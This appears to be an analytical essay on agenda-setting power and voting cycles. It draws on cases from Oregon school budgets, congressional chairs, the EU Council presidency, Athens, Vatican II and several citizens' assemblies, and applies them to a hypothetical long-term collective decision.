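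Election results can also hide cycles. In the run-off of Romania's 2009 presidential election, Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană with 50.3% of the vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that Warren Smith concluded from the campaign's polls that a third candidate, Crin Antonescu, would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană. The official result could not show this cycle because Antonescu had been eliminated in the first round.

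The recorded options are also few, and somebody has already selected them. Barbaro and Kurella's respondents rated at most nine parties or candidates, each of which bundles many policies together. If an organiser removes any one option from a three-way cycle, the remaining two can't form a cycle, and a researcher who sees only those two will count the decision as one without a cycle.

Low counts are therefore reassuring about mass votes on a settled list of options, but much less so about small bodies that write their own list. The subject of the decision also matters. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, accepts that disputes purely about dividing something are unstable in theory, but notes that some legislatures resolve them by giving nearly everyone a share. He adds that equal access to the agenda could cure any problem agenda control causes.

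### When one office keeps the agenda

An agenda setter can steer the outcome without a voting cycle if voters fear the default. Oregon's school districts provided an unusually clear test. A district could levy a fixed amount of property tax, its "tax base", but needed voters' approval for more. Some districts had tax bases so old and low that a no vote, if it stood, would close the schools.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal compared spending across these districts in the 1970s. Districts that could threaten closure spent more than otherwise similar districts, which broadly agreed with their take-it-or-leave-it model. But nobody had assigned tax bases at random. A fast-growing suburb might have had both an outdated tax base and many parents who wanted good schools. Officials could also hold another vote in the same year after a defeat, so their first offer was not final.

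In 1987 Oregon's voters changed the default for school districts that lost a budget vote. Under a new "safety net", these districts could go on collecting the previous year's tax, which kept their schools open. The same officials still wrote the proposals, but voters had less to fear from rejecting them. Romer, Rosenthal and Sean Corcoran found that this higher default limited the officials' power. Comparing the same districts before and after the change is more convincing than comparing different ones, although a new limit on property taxes in 1990 soon altered school finance again.

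Committee chairs in the US Congress have a different kind of fixed control, since they decide which bills get a hearing and have a large say in the drafting. In *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler tested whether districts receive more federal money when their representative joins a powerful committee. They compared each district with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between districts, such as poverty or the presence of a military base. Ordinary members, even those on the Appropriations Committee, brought home little or no extra money. The chairs of its subcommittees brought home more, mainly in the areas their own subcommittee controlled. In a 2018 study of influence over legislation, Berry and Fowler again traced most of the committees' advantage to their chairs.

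The comparison can't control for everything that changes when someone becomes a chair. New chairs are also more senior, and many take over just after their party has won a majority. Federal agencies may favour a chair's district without being asked, because the chair oversees their budgets. The findings show that the office is valuable, but not how much of that value comes from control of the agenda. Still, the contrast between chairs and ordinary members matters for a long reflection, because an organiser could fill a drafting committee with representatives of every view and leave nearly all its power with the person who runs it.

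Party leaders control the agenda of whole chambers. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2024) measures how often they lose that control in US state legislatures. A "roll" is a vote in which most of the majority party opposes a measure that passes anyway, because a minority of the party has joined the other side. In the paper's 2023 draft, which used 687,415 floor votes between 2011 and 2023, majority parties were rolled on 1.2% of votes on average (1.6% for Republican majorities and 0.4% for Democratic ones).

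| Who sponsored the bill | Rolls under a Democratic majority | Rolls under a Republican majority |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Both parties | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Republicans only | 1.2% | 0.9% |

A low roll rate doesn't prove that leaders are steering. If legislators line up from left to right and one party holds 60 of 100 seats, the median legislator usually belongs to that party. Most changes the median legislator wants will also suit most of the party, so rolls would be fairly rare even if nobody controlled the agenda.

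Changes in the rules give better evidence. Shor and Kistner cite research on two states that changed their rules to guarantee bills a vote in committee and, if they passed there, a vote on the floor. Rolls became more common after the change. In a comparison of all 50 states, chambers whose committees could block bills had fewer rolls. The typical bill in Shor and Kistner's data dies without a vote, so leaders' greatest influence may not appear in vote counts.

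Rules don't explain the gap between the parties, however. In the New Hampshire House, the roll rate was 4.5% under a Republican majority, fell to 0.9% during two years of Democratic control, and rose to 20% when the Republicans returned. Republican majorities were rolled more often when their members disagreed more. According to a standard theory, parties give their leaders more power as the two sides move apart, which should make rolls rarer. Shor and Kistner found the opposite among Republicans and call for a new theory. Two organisers with identical formal powers could likewise differ greatly in what they get passed, depending on how united their own side is.

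### The EU presidency

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers negotiate EU laws, passes its chair from country to country every six months. The country holding this presidency schedules meetings, decides how much time each subject gets and drafts compromise texts. It also talks privately with the other governments, so it learns more than anyone else about what each would accept.

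The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in a series of studies from 2003 that governments use the powers of the EU Council presidency for national ends. He distinguished between raising new issues, giving existing ones more or less weight, and keeping issues off the agenda. Finland, for example, used its 1999 presidency to promote the "Northern Dimension", a policy for the EU's relations with Russia and the Baltic region. Tallberg also argued that chairs help negotiations succeed, because they can find an agreement that governments would miss when hiding their true positions from one another. The chair can then steer towards the agreement it likes best among those that everyone would accept.

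Case studies can't easily show what would have happened under another chair. In *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008), Robert Thomson took a statistical approach. For many disputed issues, experts had placed each government's position and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100. Thomson found that outcomes were closer to the position of the government that held the chair when the Council adopted the law. In 2007, Jelmer Schalk and colleagues had also concluded that the presidency's extra power lies mainly in the final stage.

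This matches the laboratory groups in which one member decided when to stop. But a government in the chair may hurry to finish the laws already moving toward its position and leave the rest to its successor. Outcomes would then be closer to the chair's position even if it had not changed any text. That would still be agenda power, though a milder kind, since it affects which agreements become law and when, but not their content.

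Several other arrangements limit what a presidency can do. The European Commission, not the presidency, proposes nearly all EU legislation, and the European Parliament must approve most of it. Negotiations on a law often outlast a six-month presidency, so each presidency inherits most of its work and leaves much of it unfinished. Since 2007, groups of three successive presidencies have also written a shared 18-month programme. A government that wants to drop a subject has to persuade two partners, one of which may hold the presidency next.

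These limits help explain why the EU differs so much from the bargaining models in which a predictable rotation gives the first or last proposer nearly everything. Governments know the order of presidencies years ahead, as the players in those models do, but a Council president can't write a law alone and put it to a final vote. A long reflection that rotated the chair would get similar protection only if someone other than the chair held the right to propose. If the chair held that right too, the models would be a better guide than the EU's experience.

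### Athens: a chairman for one day

Classical Athens used the lot for agenda control more thoroughly than any modern state. Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, speak and vote, but the assembly could decide only matters that a council of 500 had first put on the agenda. The council was drawn by lot each year, with 50 men from each of ten tribes. Each tribe's 50 men served as the council's executive committee for a tenth of the year. Every day the committee drew one of its members by lot to be chairman for a night and a day. In the fifth century BC this man also presided over the assembly if it met that day.

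No one could hold the daily chairmanship twice, so with around 350 draws a year, most of the 500 councillors would have had a turn. Anyone who wanted to bribe the chairman had only hours to do it. The arrangement was close to drawing each proposer just before the proposal, as bargaining theory would recommend. The council was less powerful than its position suggests, because citizens could amend its proposals from the floor and the assembly could order it to bring a subject forward.

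The trial of the generals in 406 BC tested how much such a chairman could stop. Athens had won a sea battle near the Arginusae islands, but crews from the wrecked ships drowned in a storm afterwards, and the assembly blamed the generals. According to the historian Xenophon, the first debate ran on until it was too dark to count hands, so the assembly adjourned and told the council to propose how to try them.

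A councillor named Callixenus persuaded the council to propose a single vote on all eight generals, with no further defence. When some citizens objected that this was illegal, the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing what they wished. Another speaker moved to try the objectors along with the generals, and they withdrew their objection. Several members of the executive committee then refused to put the question to a vote. After Callixenus threatened them too, all gave in except the philosopher Socrates, who was serving his year on the council. Xenophon says in one book that Socrates was chairman that day, but his history of the war and Plato's account mention only that he was on the committee.

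The vote went ahead anyway. A defender of the generals proposed trying each man separately, and the first show of hands favoured him. Someone lodged a formal objection, the officials held a second vote, and this time the council's proposal won. The assembly condemned all eight, and Athens executed the six who had come home.

The lot had put an honest man in a position to object, but no member of the committee, including the daily chairman, had a veto that could withstand an angry crowd. The lot also didn't protect the drafting, since one determined councillor got the council to bundle eight verdicts into one question, which mattered more than who presided. The repeated vote shows how close the result was and how much depended on when the voting stopped. Xenophon disliked Athenian democracy and may have exaggerated his account of the crowd, and one notorious trial is weak evidence of how the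 system worked on ordinary days.

### Lotteries for members' bills

Several parliaments still allocate a small part of their agenda by lot. Governments control most of the timetable, but members outside the government can enter a draw for the chance to introduce their own bill. Because the draw is random, researchers can compare winners with losers almost as in a controlled experiment.

*A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success* (2014), by Peter Loewen and colleagues, examines a lottery in Canada's House of Commons for the right to propose one bill or motion. Governing-party members who won that right gained about 2.7 percentage points in the next election, while opposition members who won it gained nothing measurable.

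The study is good evidence that voters reward some members for having a chance to propose. It did not measure whether Canada's laws moved closer to what the lottery winners wanted, which is what matters for agenda power. That would be hard to measure because most members' bills fail and those that pass concern different subjects. A researcher would need to know which bill each loser intended to propose and what became of the same idea without the lottery.

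Individual cases suggest that drawing lots can bring up questions that party leaders prefer to avoid. In New Zealand, parliamentary staff draw members' bills by lot, and bills on same-sex marriage and assisted dying both reached Parliament this way before becoming law. In Britain, David Steel came third in the 1966 ballot for private members' bills and used his place to introduce what became the Abortion Act 1967. These are famous successes, however, and nobody knows how long the same reforms would have taken without the draw.

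Steel's bill passed only because the government gave it extra debating time, in addition to its place in the lottery. Opponents regularly kill other members' bills by talking until the time runs out. Many British members enter the ballot without a bill in mind, and campaign groups and government departments then offer the winners ready-made texts, so better-organised people can still decide what a winner proposes. In a long reflection, a randomly chosen participant with little time or expertise might similarly rely on whoever offered a polished draft, or on an AI system supplied by the organiser.

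### A decision taken only once

Rotation works in the EU partly because it repeats. With 27 members and six-month terms, each country takes the chair every thirteen and a half years. A government that exploits its term will soon have to work under a chair from a country it has annoyed, and small advantages roughly balance out over the decades. Neither effect would apply to a single vote on settling the galaxies, because only one participant would hold the chair.

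A low average frequency of cycles is also a poor guide to a single case. If 10% of decisions involve a cycle, a legislature that makes hundreds of decisions can tolerate a few arbitrary results and revisit the worst. A long reflection could not rely on such an average, and its final questions would not be a typical sample, because they would be the ones that had resisted agreement longest. Legislators may have learned from the 1956 vote on the Powell amendment how to vote in 1957, but people who make an irreversible decision cannot go back and correct it with what they learn.

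The lessons that transfer best concern features of a decision that matter even when it is made only once. Oregon's officials gained because voters feared the default, and a long reflection could prevent this by making continued delay safe before anyone votes. The council's proposal in 406 BC was dangerous because it combined separate verdicts and cut off debate, and an assembly could ban both in advance.

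Athens also shows the value of a pause between deciding and acting. In 427 BC the assembly voted to kill every man in the rebel city of Mytilene and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many citizens regretted the decision, and the officials in charge agreed to reopen the question. The assembly narrowly reversed itself, and a second ship arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. In 415 BC the general Nicias asked the chairman for another vote on whether to invade Sicily, but the expedition sailed and ended in disaster.

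In both cases, the chance of a second vote depended on who happened to be presiding. A long reflection could instead make the second vote compulsory, schedule it well after the first and have a different person chair it. This would give participants time to find out how the first agenda was drawn up, and to change it before any ship left. It would not remove a majority cycle, and someone would still have to decide how long to wait between votes.

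## Case reports of deliberative assemblies: who set the questions and whether members could change them

Most legislators inherit their rules and have years to learn how to use them. Participants in a long reflection would join a new body whose questions, papers and procedures somebody else had already prepared. Members of four assemblies have been in this position: a church council in Rome in 1962, a citizens' assembly in Canada in 2004, a global assembly on the climate in 2021, and a permanent citizens' council that began work in Belgium in 2019.

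Reports on these cases show what the organisers fixed in advance and where members managed to change it. But nobody ran any of the assemblies twice with different agendas, so the reports can't show how much the agendas affected the results.

### The Second Vatican Council: ballots and a list of names

Pope John XXIII called the world's Catholic bishops to the Second Vatican Council to restate the Church's teaching for the modern world. He set the council's rules in *Appropinquante Concilio* (John XXIII, 1962), two months before it opened. Commissions he had appointed spent two years writing drafts for the bishops to discuss. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vatican Council II*, the Theological Commission alone prepared eight. One German cardinal put the total at about 70 drafts and more than 1,000 pages, and pointed out that the decrees of all earlier councils together filled fewer than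 800.

At the first working session of the Second Vatican Council, on 13 October 1962, the bishops had to elect 160 members to ten new commissions. The commissions would decide which amendments came back to the council for a vote, and so would largely control the final texts. Officials gave each bishop blank ballots and a list of everyone who had served on the preparatory commissions. Few of the bishops knew one another, so it was easiest to copy names from the list.

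In *The Elections to the Conciliar Commissions*, the theologian Joseph Komonchak (1999) compared the participants' accounts of what happened next. Cardinal Achille Liénart of Lille recalled asking permission to speak from the presiding cardinal, who refused because the agenda did not include a discussion. Liénart stood up anyway and asked for time to find out about the candidates. Cardinal Josef Frings of Cologne supported him, the bishops applauded, and the presidents postponed the vote for three days.

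Bishops from different countries used the delay to draw up 34 lists of their own. A coalition of mostly northern and central Europeans proposed 112 candidates from around the world, more than 70% of whom won seats. Newspapers called it a revolt. Even so, almost 60% of the winners had served on a preparatory commission, though the figure might have been much higher without the delay.

Komonchak also reports that, nine months earlier, the council's secretary had suggested asking the bishops' conferences for candidates, but nothing came of it. The list may therefore have resulted from poor planning rather than a plot. An organiser can gain this kind of power without meaning to, because people choosing quickly among strangers tend to rely on whatever list the staff hand out. It also helped that Liénart and Frings both sat at the presidents' table, where they could easily interrupt, which an ordinary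 bishop at the back might have found harder.

### The Second Vatican Council: a question that needed two thirds

In November the bishops turned to a draft on the sources of revelation, which treated scripture and Church tradition as two separate sources. Critics thought it would offend Protestants and restrict biblical scholars. *The Conciliar Discussion on the Sources of Revelation* (Komonchak, 2012) reconstructs the debate from the council's official record. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, who led the commission that prepared the draft, began by arguing that only the Pope could choose the council's subjects. He said the bishops could correct the official draft but should not discuss the rival drafts some of them were passing around.

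Cardinal Julius Döpfner replied that the Pope's own rules let any bishop call for a draft's rejection. However, the rules did not provide for a vote on whether a draft was a suitable starting point, so the bishops had no procedure for rejecting one together before going through it chapter by chapter.

On the fifth day of debate, the presidents asked the bishops to vote on whether the council should stop discussing the draft, so a bishop who disliked the text had to vote yes. Many bishops left their seats to ask what the question meant, and some exchanged ballots they had marked wrongly. Of the 2,209 who voted, 1,368 voted to stop, 822 voted to continue and 19 cast invalid ballots. The presidents required a two-thirds majority, or 1,473 votes.

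| Question | Votes in favour | Votes needed | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the discussion stop? (the actual question) | 1,368 | 1,473 | The council goes on discussing it |
| Should the discussion continue? (the reverse, if nobody changed sides) | 822 | 1,473 | The council drops it |

The motion to stop received 1,368 votes, 105 short of the required two thirds, so the council had to continue with a draft that only 37% of the voters wanted to keep discussing. If the question had been reversed, the critics would have needed only 737 votes to end the discussion. Time's *Pope John XXIII's New Pentecost* gives the same vote count and also says that it fell short of two thirds.

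Witnesses and historians disagree about who chose the wording. Cardinal Franz König, who opposed the draft, later called it a stratagem by the council's secretariat. The historian Giovanni Caprile attributed it to Cardinal Ernesto Ruffini, who supported the draft and had dictated a similar formula to Frings by telephone. *The First Session and After, October 1962–September 1963* blames the Doctrinal Commission for finding a "technical loophole" in the two-thirds rule.

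There was also a respectable legal argument for the wording. The rules assumed that the council would discuss every draft it received, and one bishop argued that a vote on whether to begin the detailed discussion would be invalid. Frings, a leading opponent of the draft, told the bishops that he agreed to the proposal with all his heart. An honest reading of the rules may therefore have given one side an enormous advantage.

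The next morning, the secretary announced that the Pope had withdrawn the draft from debate. A new commission would revise it, with members from the Theological Commission and the Secretariat for Christian Unity. The original drafters had refused the Secretariat's help. According to *The Council That Might Have Been*, none of the other doctrinal drafts came to a formal vote, because they would clearly all need revision. In 1965 the council approved a thoroughly rewritten text on revelation by 2,344 votes to 6.

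The majority got its way because the convener sided with it and had the authority to set the rule aside. A pope who liked the draft could have let the result stand without breaking any rules. The 822 were not permanently opposed to a new text, since almost all the bishops accepted one in the final vote, after a commission that included both sides had rewritten the draft.

### British Columbia: choosing a voting system

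The government of British Columbia convened its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform after two elections in which seats poorly matched votes. In 1996 the Liberals won more votes than their rivals but fewer seats, and in 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. The assembly had 160 members drawn by lot, two from each district and two Indigenous members. They spent most of 2004 deciding whether the province needed a new voting system. Any system they recommended would go straight to a referendum, so politicians could not shelve it.

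Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, distinguished three ways an agenda can shape a decision. It can keep a problem out of the discussion, leave out possible answers, or set up a procedure that favours one answer. British Columbia's assembly had all three to some degree.

The terms of reference published by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform limited it to how votes become seats, and any new system had to fit Canada's constitution and the Westminster model of government. The Assembly's *What is the scope of the Assembly's mandate?* (2003) told the public that members would not examine campaign finance, electoral boundaries or electronic voting. Its *Summary of Recommendations* records that the government had taken the main limits from a report it had commissioned.

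Members soon narrowed the alternatives to two. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank candidates in districts that each elect several representatives. Under the mixed member proportional system (MMP), each district elects one representative, and extra members from party lists bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote.

The staff told members that the legislature had to keep 79 seats, although the written mandate did not say so. This made MMP less attractive because giving some of those seats to party lists would have meant enlarging the local districts, and the two largest already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members later said that the ruling had probably made the assembly more likely to choose STV.

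The staff also suggested designing an STV system first because it would be easier. It required about five decisions, and members finished it in a weekend. MMP required 15 or 16, many of which affected one another, and after a frustrating weekend members had only an outline. A week or two later they chose STV by 123 votes to 31.

Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, nevertheless concluded that the choice was the members' own. She had attended nearly all of their weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of them. Her best evidence is that every small group ranked strong majority government as the least important value, although the lecturers had presented stable majority government as the greatest strength of the existing system. Members objected that a stable government could ignore voters between elections, and they chose local representation, proportionality and voter choice as their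 criteria.

The experts' influence also doesn't fully explain the result, because several expert panels in Canada had recommended MMP. Many members had a favourite before anyone designed either system. One of them recalls in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Reflections on the Citizens' Assembly* that STV and MMP were both clear contenders when deliberation began. For MMP to win, at least 47 of the 154 voters would have had to switch. The order of the two design weekends probably did not change that many votes, but the limit of 79 seats shaped arguments for much longer, and its effect is harder to rule out.

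Some limits came from the members. Lang quotes one who found the representation of women and Indigenous people practically taboo, because any discussion of it quickly became emotional. The small groups also had to report a few preferences they agreed on, so minority views often did not reach the full assembly.

The government also kept the power to set the threshold for the referendum. In 2005, 57.3% of voters supported STV, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but the proposal needed 60%, so the old system stayed. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39%.

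### The Global Assembly: a script from the conveners

The Global Assembly of 2021 is closer in scale to a long reflection, though it lasted only 12 weeks. A group of civil-society organisations convened it around COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They picked 100 places at random, giving more weight to densely populated ones, and local partners recruited candidates nearby. A second lottery chose 100 of them as members, who roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. Members met online to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way".

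The conveners fixed that question, wrote an information booklet, selected the experts and gave the small-group facilitators a detailed script for each session. For *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 of the 20 facilitators. Almost none had helped design the process. One said that the plan at first seemed "carved in stone", and another called it a bible. Some did not know why the conveners had chosen certain topics.

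The facilitators gradually changed how the sessions worked. They compared notes on WhatsApp, allowed more time for difficult exercises, and used music, photographs and family stories to get members talking to one another. Because the groups met in different time zones, a facilitator in one region could warn colleagues about a problem hours before their sessions began. At weekly meetings, the facilitators asked the conveners for changes and got some. But they could not change the question, the membership, the experts' material or the goals of the sessions.

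Members disagreed very little. Of the 70 who answered the final survey, 55% thought only a few other members held different views from their own, and 21% thought nobody did. Some facilitators blamed a lack of time, material that was hard to follow, and information they considered one-sided. One said members often paraphrased the booklet.

That doesn't prove the booklet produced the agreement. Members may have agreed from the start that climate change was serious, or been too polite to argue with strangers through an interpreter. The assembly had no comparison group with a different booklet, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

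The conveners' editors also controlled the drafting. They combined note-takers' records of each group's ideas into a People's Declaration. Members discussed the text, saw three revisions and voted on each section, so they could object to what the editors had written. It was harder to restore an idea the editors had left out, especially since no group had heard all the other groups' discussions. Some facilitators did not know at first what the editors' role would be.

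British Columbia's members had most of a year, met in person and could do their own research. These differences fit the pattern Newig found in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, a review of 92 empirical studies. Experts clearly influence what citizens recommend, and their influence is more likely to be excessive when time is short, the subject is highly technical or the selection of experts is opaque. Members show more independence when they have plenty of time and hear experts who disagree. A long reflection could easily provide the time, but someone would still have to choose the experts.

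### Narrow and open remits

An organiser could give members more freedom by asking an open question, though this has drawbacks too. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised such assemblies. At the narrow extreme, a Finnish assembly assessed 14 proposals that the government had already written. France gave the members of its assembly much more freedom, and their proposals included a constitutional change to make the destruction of ecosystems a crime.

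A narrow remit lets members study each proposal properly and makes a government more likely to act on the results. The British climate assembly covered so many subjects that it split its members into groups, and officials then doubted recommendations that only a few people had discussed in depth. A long list of recommendations also makes it easy for a government to adopt the convenient ones and ignore the rest. But a narrow remit can prevent members from questioning the assumptions behind it, and members who feel the agenda is leading them towards the sponsor's preferred answer may stop regarding the recommendations as their own.

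Pfeffer concludes that whether a narrow or an open remit is better depends on the authorities. A narrow remit is more useful when they want to act and need help, while an open one gives members room to challenge them when they are unwilling. But the authorities usually choose the remit, and he thinks governments are unlikely to pick agendas that challenge themselves. His evidence is expert opinion, mostly from western Europe, and most of his interviewees leaned towards helping governments.

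He defines scope by how much time members have for each proposal, which suggests that part of the trade-off would disappear in a long reflection, since an assembly with centuries to spare could study many questions in depth. A narrow remit would also become more dangerous over such a period, because it would bind later generations to the questions that seemed important to the founders. The other drawback of openness would remain, as the people with the power to settle the galaxies might ignore conclusions they had never asked for.

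Organisers can shape an assembly's conclusions even when its question is open. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, calls citizens' assemblies "consensus machines" and argues that their results look tidy because organisers frame the issue, group similar ideas, moderate the discussion, hold votes and limit the time. Each of these steps can leave an unresolved disagreement out of the final report.

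### Belgium: citizens who choose the topics

In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, a region of about 80,000 people, gave the choice of topics to citizens drawn by lot. A citizens' council of 24 people picks each topic from suggestions by the parliament, the government, groups of at least 100 residents and the council itself. A separate assembly of 25 to 50 residents, also drawn by lot, then discusses the topic and writes recommendations. Council members come from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months, with a third leaving every six months.

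This arrangement separates the people who choose the question from those who answer it, much as Athens did with its council of 500. A council member who wants a particular answer can try to pick a favourable question, but cannot control who will debate it. Regular replacement of council members also makes it hard for a faction to keep control of the agenda. The parliament still decides what happens to the recommendations, but it must debate them publicly and give reasons for any it rejects.

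The parliament also wrote the founding rules, and its staff run the council's secretariat. Topics normally have to fall within the Community's powers, which exclude areas such as Belgian defence policy. The council's early choices were care for the sick and elderly, inclusive education, and housing. Politicians were already discussing all three, which may mean that citizens and politicians have similar priorities, or that the council prefers subjects on which it expects the parliament to listen.

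Evaluations do not yet settle which explanation is right. Researchers have mostly studied how the system came about and how its designers meant it to work. Pfeffer treats it as a case of full citizen control over the agenda, and in 2024 he still listed comparing it with government-controlled cases, such as Finland's, as future research. A good study would also record the topics the council rejected, because these would reveal more about its independence than the few it accepted.

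A long reflection could copy this separation of roles, and its agenda council might well raise questions that a single organiser would avoid, but the council would still choose the order and wording of the questions. If the assembly's preferences formed a majority cycle, a randomly chosen council could determine the winner just as a chair could, perhaps without realising it.

### Does discussion put people on one line?

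The main reply to the voting theorems is that discussion makes such cycles less likely. People can still disagree about the best option, as long as they come to see the dispute along a single dimension, so that their preferences are single-peaked.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in their 2013 study of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the questionnaire again. The researchers looked for the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and measured the share of rankings that fitted it.

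With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. In the dispute about the galaxies, each bloc ranks a different option last, so any line fits exactly two of the three blocs. Two thirds is the lowest possible score with three options, because there is always an option that at most a third of the voters rank last, and that option can go in the middle.

The share generally rose after deliberation, especially among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase, so the rise was not simply due to growing consensus. The result supports the reply to the theorems, but the effect was weakest on the familiar, prominent issues that most resemble the final disputes of a long reflection.

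A cycle can occur even when a very high share of people rank the options along one line. Suppose 49 people out of 100 rank the options a, b, c, another 49 rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. The first 98 all fit a line with b in the middle. Yet a beats b by 51 to 49, b beats c by 98 to 2, and c beats a by 51 to 49. Richard Niemi calculated in 1969 that cycles become rarer as the share on one line grows, but his result concerns electorates drawn at random, and a group split as evenly as this one can still produce a cycle.

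Discussion can also make matters worse. In 2021, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated groups whose members announced their rankings and moved towards one another's. When members were fairly open to others' views, discussion brought the group closer to a structure like single-peakedness that also allows ties for first place. When members strongly favoured their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles. The simulated members were simple and exchanged rankings without reasons, so the result points to a risk in stubborn groups more than it predicts how real groups will behave.

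### Where the line comes from

The organiser may also supply the line. A briefing has to describe the options in some order and explain how they differ, and readers may adopt that description. The three blocs rank happy lives (a), untouched galaxies (b) and division (c) in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The briefing might leave each bloc's favourite unchanged but persuade the one bloc that doesn't fit the line to swap its second and third choices.

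| What the briefing says the dispute is about | Options in order | Bloc that changes its ranking | Option that beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the galaxies people should settle | b, c, a | Bloc 1, to a, c, b | **c** |
| How much common government the plan needs | c, b, a | Bloc 3, to c, b, a | **b** |
| How many moral views should shape the galaxies | b, a, c | Bloc 2, to b, a, c | **a** |

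The option that the briefing puts in the middle becomes the Condorcet winner, so the cycle disappears and the order of votes no longer matters. But the organiser has still chosen the result. This would be harder to detect than a manipulated order, because an auditor who checked every possible agenda would find the same winner each time.

Organisers of deliberative polls usually ask an advisory group with varied views to check that the briefing is balanced. This guards against unfair arguments for one end of a scale, but the advisers may all overlook that the options could have been placed on a different scale. For example, a briefing could treat happy lives and wilderness fairly and still make a division between them look like the natural compromise.

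A field experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, gives some evidence that discussion has an effect of its own. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues reported in 2010 on a deliberative poll about airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half began with revenue sharing. Comparing the halves midway let the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from that of preparing for the event. The discussions had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, the less familiar issue. But both halves received the same written briefing, so the experiment can't show whether participants worked out the structure of the issue together or just absorbed the structure the briefing gave them.

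British Columbia's assembly suggests that members can replace a criterion they are given. Its lecturers presented stable government as a major consideration, but the members ranked it last. The Global Assembly's members had less time and depended more on the booklet, and they seem to have questioned their material less.

A long reflection could test its briefings by giving each of several groups a briefing built around a different account of what the dispute is about. In the three-bloc example, each group would report a clear and stable winner, and people would discover the problem only by comparing the groups' answers.
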